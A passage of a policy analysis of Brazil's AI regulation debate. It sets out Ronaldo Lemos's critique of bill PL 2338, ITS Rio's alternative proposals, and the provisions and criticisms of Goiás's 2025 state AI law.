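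The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, goes much further than Lemos. In 2026, ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* called the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argued that the EU uses access to its market to push poorer countries into adopting rules that raise costs, strain their regulators and favour Western companies. It advised those countries not to adopt the EU's rules wholesale and to develop flexible rules with their neighbours instead.

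ITIF makes the argument about state capacity that Lemos leaves out, but most of its evidence is about data protection. It cites a study in which growing restrictions on data cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The EU's data protection regulation began to apply only in May 2018, so these figures are weak evidence of its effects and no evidence of the AI Act's.

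ITIF also reports that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries whose data protection the EU formally recognises as adequate, which suggests that following Europe can benefit a country's trade. The AI Act offers no equivalent benefit, so a country that copied it would take on the costs without gaining the same kind of access to the European market. This is a stronger argument against copying the Act than the one about output.

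Other scholars and advocates reject the idea that a country must choose between regulation and innovation, which Lucas Costa dos Anjos calls a false dichotomy (dos Anjos, in *The “Brussels Effect” and beyond*). But he also thinks the worldwide rush to legislate has led to impulsive decisions, and that AI rules should reflect each country's infrastructure, research capacity and social priorities. On those points he is close to Lemos. He adds that national rules must still work together, because technology supply chains cross borders.

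Data Privacy Brasil, which Bruno Bioni co-founded, made a similar argument in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*. In *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, its research on AI proposals around the world, the organization found similarities among the proposals but urged countries like Brazil to consider where local conditions differ. The bill's supporters thus accept much of the case for local adaptation, but disagree with Lemos about whether PL 2338 is adapted enough to Brazil.

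How much of Lemos's argument applies elsewhere depends on the country. A country with no investment plan would have more reason to worry about adopting EU-style legal duties without investment to accompany them, and a country with no working data protection authority would find those duties harder to enforce. Chile may be a useful comparison for Brazil. In February 2026 it led the launch of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American data, even as the region was following the EU on regulation, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

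## What does Lemos want instead?

Lemos wants a national AI law that covers work and competition as well as risk. He wants Brazil to agree on a plan for AI first and then write the law through a wide public consultation. He set out most of this in the second half of his Senate testimony in September 2024. The Goiás law of May 2025 is the closest existing example of what he asked for, although it covers only one state.

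### The tripod

Lemos told the senators that a Brazilian law needed three parts, which he called a *tripé*, or tripod. The first is risk, which he would keep, though he thought it took up nearly all of PL 2338. The second is work, which covers training workers, raising productivity and preparing people for future jobs. The third combines competition and competitiveness. He wanted the law to stop AI from concentrating economic power in a few companies, and to help Brazilian industry and agriculture succeed at home and abroad.

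The two aims in the third leg can conflict. A government that wants a strong national AI company might let that company buy its rivals, while a competition authority would want to block the purchases. Lemos did not say which aim should come first.

The bill the Senate passed three months later does mention the legs Lemos said were missing. In an English translation of the text from Brazil's National Congress (2024), Article 1 lists "stimulating responsible innovation and competitiveness" among the law's aims, though an aim does not oblige anyone to spend money. The bill also deals with AI's effects on workers, but covering work does not necessarily make a law easier on companies. At a Chamber seminar in November 2025, Rodolfo Fücher of the software industry association ABES objected to this part of the bill because he feared courts would order companies to reduce those effects, according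 to Carneiro and Fernandes in *Informação Técnica*.

Some of the bill's defenders also want stronger action on competition. Bioni and colleagues asked the Chamber to give Brazil's competition authority, Cade, a stronger role against monopolies in AI. They also wanted money for digital literacy and a compulsory periodic review of the national AI plan.

### ITS Rio's proposal for the bill

Lemos's institute, ITS Rio, had already suggested a similar structure in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023*, which it finished on 8 May 2024 for the office of the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. The note names no individual author, so it is safer to treat it as the institute's position than as Lemos's own. It proposed rebuilding the bill around competitiveness, risk control and innovation. Jobs came under competitiveness, and ITS Rio wanted the law to cover AI in the school curriculum and retraining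 through the Sistema S, Brazil's network of business-run training and social service bodies.

For competitiveness, ITS Rio took its models from two British regulators, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA had identified three dangers:

- Companies that control essential inputs could deny them to rivals.
- Large companies could use their position in existing markets to limit the choice of AI products.
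- Partnerships between the leading companies could strengthen the power they already have.

ITS Rio wanted Brazil's competition authorities to have faster procedures and software for monitoring AI markets. It did not draft articles for this part of the law, but it offered to help write them.

ITS Rio drafted articles on regulatory sandboxes in which it wanted Brazil to copy more from Europe. The April 2024 draft let authorities authorise sandboxes. ITS Rio would have required authorities to promote them, guaranteed funding for at least one, and given small companies priority, citing the AI Act for each change. This is consistent with Lemos's complaint that Brazil had copied Europe's duties without its support for companies, but harder to reconcile with his wish for a wholly original law.

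### Consultation and the Marco Civil

Lemos's model for writing the AI law is the Marco Civil. In 2009 and 2010, the Ministry of Justice and his research centre at the time ran an online consultation, first on the topics the Marco Civil should cover and then on a draft. People could argue about the law's purpose before anyone had fixed its structure. According to Wikipedia's biography of Lemos, he wrote the first version of the bill from the contributions.

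He thought the Senate had fallen well short of this. In his May 2024 column, he called the 14-day comment period on the April draft an "equally artificial consultation". According to the Senate's record, he added in September that it had published the contributions only after a freedom-of-information request, but he did not say who had made the request. ITS Rio also complained that nobody had formally explained which suggestions the drafters accepted and why, as Brazil's central bank does after its consultations.

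Lemos called the Senate's hearings excellent but objected that most Brazilians, including people who worked in technology, did not know the bill existed. Senator Marcos Pontes said there had been more than ten hearings, most of which he had chaired. Members of the public could send in questions by phone or online. Nine were read out at Lemos's hearing, although the chair left most of the answers to the committee.

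The number of hearings does not resolve that objection, because hearings mainly reach the people the Senate invites. But Lemos's complaint about time weakened. In May he had asked for a three-month consultation, and the committee did not approve the bill until December. Critics therefore had much longer than three months to respond, though without the structured public consultation he wanted.

### Selling clean energy to data centres

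Lemos's first specific proposal was that the law should help Brazil sell clean energy to the AI industry. He told the senators that the country could grow rich by supplying data centres, selling renewable energy certificates worldwide and investing in green hydrogen. He said that 93.1% of Brazil's energy was clean, that the next-ranked country was far behind, and that data centres would use 4.5% of the planet's energy in the coming years.

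The first figure is roughly right for electricity but not for energy as a whole, which includes fuel for cars, lorries and factories. EPE, the federal energy research company, put renewables at about 89% of Brazil's electricity in 2023 and 49% of its total energy. Brazil is also not the only country with such clean electricity, since Norway, Iceland and Paraguay get nearly all of theirs from renewables. Brazil does lead the G20 on this measure, which may be what Lemos meant.

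His figure for data centres is high. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% by 2030. Their share of all energy would be much smaller, since electricity is about a fifth of the energy that consumers and companies use.

These errors do not undermine the basic idea, because data centres run on electricity and Brazil's is unusually clean. The plan to sell certificates is weaker. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and a company buys it to support a claim about the power it uses. But the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate carbon accounting, requires the certificate to come from the market where the company uses the electricity, so a data centre in Virginia could not normally use a Brazilian one. Brazil would probably earn more by attracting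 data centres.

It is also unclear why this belongs in the AI law. Congress could change the tax rules through the separate data-centre bill that Ribeiro prefers, without reopening the dispute over AI risks.

### Buying computing equipment with other countries

Lemos also wanted Brazil to join other countries in buying what it needs to train and develop AI models. He compared this to the international consortia through which Brazil had bought vaccines. Governments may get a better price by placing one large order together. Lemos thought joint buying would give Brazil more technological autonomy.

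The comparison with vaccines is useful but imperfect. Countries can divide a shipment of vaccines by the dose, but a large computing cluster has to be in one place, so the buyers would have to agree on who hosts it and when each of them can use it. They would also compete for chips with technology companies that place far larger orders. The vaccine consortium COVAX had a similar problem during the pandemic, when it struggled to get early doses because rich countries had already reserved them.

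Lemos did not name partner countries, a budget or the equipment he had in mind, so his proposal is a direction for policy. Brazil could pursue much of it through procurement agreements without waiting for PL 2338.

### Principles-based and sectoral regulation

Brazil's Chamber has already passed a principles-based AI bill, PL 21/2020, on 29 September 2021. The Rio Times reported that the bill sets principles and guidelines for AI and leaves the government to issue guidelines on risk management. At the 2025 seminar, Fücher praised it as more principles-based than PL 2338 and more respectful of existing laws.

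Lemos did not mention PL 21/2020 in his 2024 column or his testimony, so Fücher's view should not be attributed to him. He wanted the law to include training, energy and international purchasing, which do not fit easily into a short statement of principles. He objected to what PL 2338 left out at least as much as to its length.

Lemos wanted each sector to have more opportunities to help write the law, and he wanted industry and agriculture to use AI more. Both are compatible with a single national law, and he did not ask the senators to leave AI regulation to each field's own authority.

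ITS Rio went further towards sectoral regulation. In a May 2024 note, it recommended that Brazil drop the bill's fixed risk levels and regularly review the uses of AI in each sector, collecting evidence about their risks before deciding how strictly to regulate them. The institute argued that legislators could not predict how people would understand AI even in the near future, and that each new draft had fragmented the risk categories further.

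For hospital triage software, this would mean testing how often a product misjudged patients before deciding which duties its developer should have. Rules set this way could follow the evidence more closely than a list written in advance. But if regulators gathered the evidence only after hospitals had started using the software, patients would bear the risk until then. ITS Rio referred, though, to tests that regulators already use to classify products, so some of the evidence could be available before the software is sold.

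Lemos took a milder position in September. He called risk a leg of the tripod that "we already have" and did not ask the senators to abolish the risk levels. He may have agreed with his institute's proposal, but his testimony does not show it.

### The Goiás law

The law of the state of Goiás offers more detail. According to Wikipedia's biography of Lemos, he led the drafting after a consultation run by ITS Rio and Abranet, an association of internet companies. This is weak evidence of his role, and the official text, Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025), lists only the governor, Ronaldo Caiado, as its author.

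Other evidence does point to ITS Rio's involvement. The law provides for retraining through the Sistema S, as the institute had proposed for the federal bill. Caiado appointed Fabro Steibel and Celina Bottino, both of ITS Rio, as two of the AI specialists on the law's advisory council, according to Governo de Goiás' *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025* (2025). Lemos is not on the council. He probably had an important part in the law, but not every article necessarily came from him.

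The law covers most of what he had asked of the Senate, although some parts are thin.

| Lemos's aim | What the Goiás law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Human oversight and audits for some systems | Fines for companies that break the rules |
| Work | Courses, retraining and a study of people affected by automation | A guaranteed budget |
| Competitiveness | Tax incentives, a public computing centre and a sandbox | A guaranteed budget |
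| Competition | A general commitment to free competition and a preference for open-source AI | Powers to stop monopolies |

#### Freedom to develop AI

Article 2(X) forbids public authorities to presume any risk from technologies that have lawful purposes and are still in development or not yet in use. The state could not treat unfinished triage software as dangerous merely because it was meant for emergencies. Authorities could still act on evidence, such as a failed test, and this rule no longer applies once a hospital uses the product. This is nearly the opposite of the AI Act, which requires checks before sale based on a product's intended use.

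Article 6 leaves companies free to develop, sell and use AI for lawful purposes and lets the state intervene only in exceptional cases. Article 7 limits audits to cases where they are absolutely necessary and technically feasible.

Article 4 requires the state government, but not private companies, to prefer open-source software and models in its own AI projects unless the responsible body gives a technical reason for choosing something else.

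#### The advisory council and the sandbox

Articles 27 to 31 create an advisory council, the NEI-IA, within the governor's General Secretariat of Government. The council had until mid-August 2025, 90 days from the law's publication, to adopt its internal rules. It missed the deadline because Caiado did not appoint its members until 15 October.

Articles 32 to 38 create a permanent sandbox that the council supervises. Companies, universities and research centres can apply, and projects that use open-source AI get extra weight in the selection. The council sets the length of each trial, can issue certificates to participants and must publish reports on the results.

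#### Audits and critical areas

The law is stricter on two kinds of AI. Article 44 covers autonomous agents, which are systems that act without continuous human supervision. Outside the sandbox, they must have effective human oversight and tell users that they are artificial, and the article also provides for periodic audits by accredited outsiders.

Article 48 covers AI built into devices, from medical equipment to household appliances. All such devices must have strong cybersecurity and technical documentation, and those used in critical areas such as health, public security, transport and infrastructure must also undergo regular independent audits. So the law still contains some risk-based regulation.

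Article 48 places the same duties on developers, operators and distributors, and in this it resembles the part of PL 2338 that ITS Rio's figures made look burdensome. The maker of a smart refrigerator would have to document the product's potential risks, while the AI Act would normally give that maker few or no specific duties. But Article 48 would not cover triage software that runs on a remote server, even though a mistake by that software could kill a patient.

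#### Criticism of the law

Bioni and colleagues objected that the law put the rights of developers and operators ahead of those of the people AI affects. The chapter they quoted also covers users and non-users, and the law gives people who use state services a right to human review of AI decisions. But the law's general right to information about automated decisions does not apply when a human makes the final decision or when a system is used only for security. The security exception matters because Bioni and colleagues cited faulty facial recognition in Goiás as an example of the harm AI was already doing there.

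They also criticised the incentives for data centres, because the law did not clearly reserve computing capacity for Brazilian companies and universities. The planned public computing centre partly addresses this problem, since it is meant to serve researchers, students and small companies. The law does not require private data centres to serve these groups.

Their third objection was that a council inside the state government would be open to political interference. The council's president does come from the General Secretariat. But the council is advisory and cannot fine companies, so weak enforcement may be a bigger problem than biased enforcement.

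The law's quick passage is also somewhat at odds with Lemos's views on consultation. The bill reached the state assembly on 13 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, and Caiado signed it six days later. Costa (2026), in *Candidato à Presidência, Caiado transformou Goiás em laboratório de leis*, reported that the assembly approved it within 48 hours and without debate. The vote was unanimous, according to O Popular's *IA com sotaque goiano*. The earlier consultation by ITS Rio and Abranet may have improved the draft, but legislators had far less time with it than the 14 days Lemos had found too short for the federal draft.

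#### What Goiás can show about a national law

Even if the Goiás law succeeds, it will be a limited test of Lemos's ideas for Brazil, because the federal constitution reserves civil law, data protection and information technology law largely for Congress. The state's sandbox can therefore relax only the state's own rules. Goiás cannot change who pays for harm caused by AI, create a national copyright regime or excuse medical software from the health regulator's requirements.

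Companies might also move to Goiás from other states to collect its incentives, which would add jobs in Goiás but perhaps not in Brazil as a whole. If AI companies in Goiás grew, it would be hard to tell whether lighter rules or public money had helped them.

The money so far has gone to research and start-ups. Paulo (2026), in *Com foco na IA, governo de Goiás anuncia investimento*, reports that in June 2026 the state announced R$78 million for the AI centre at the Federal University of Goiás through 2031, including R$40 million for a data centre and a laboratory for autonomous vehicles. On 3 December, Jornal de Brasília's *Goiás lança programa de R$ 2 milhões para startups de IA* (2026) reported a programme that will give ten start-ups R$200,000 each. Applications are open until February 2027, so the programme has no results yet.

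Although Goiás prefers open-source AI, it plans to give thousands of civil servants Google's Gemini, which is not open source, according to Ariadne (2026), in *Goiás será o primeiro estado do Brasil a oferecer inteligência artificial Gemini*. The law allows this if the government gives a technical justification, which the advisory council must review first. In 2029, after the law has been in force for four years, the state must hold a public hearing on whether its AI policy is working.
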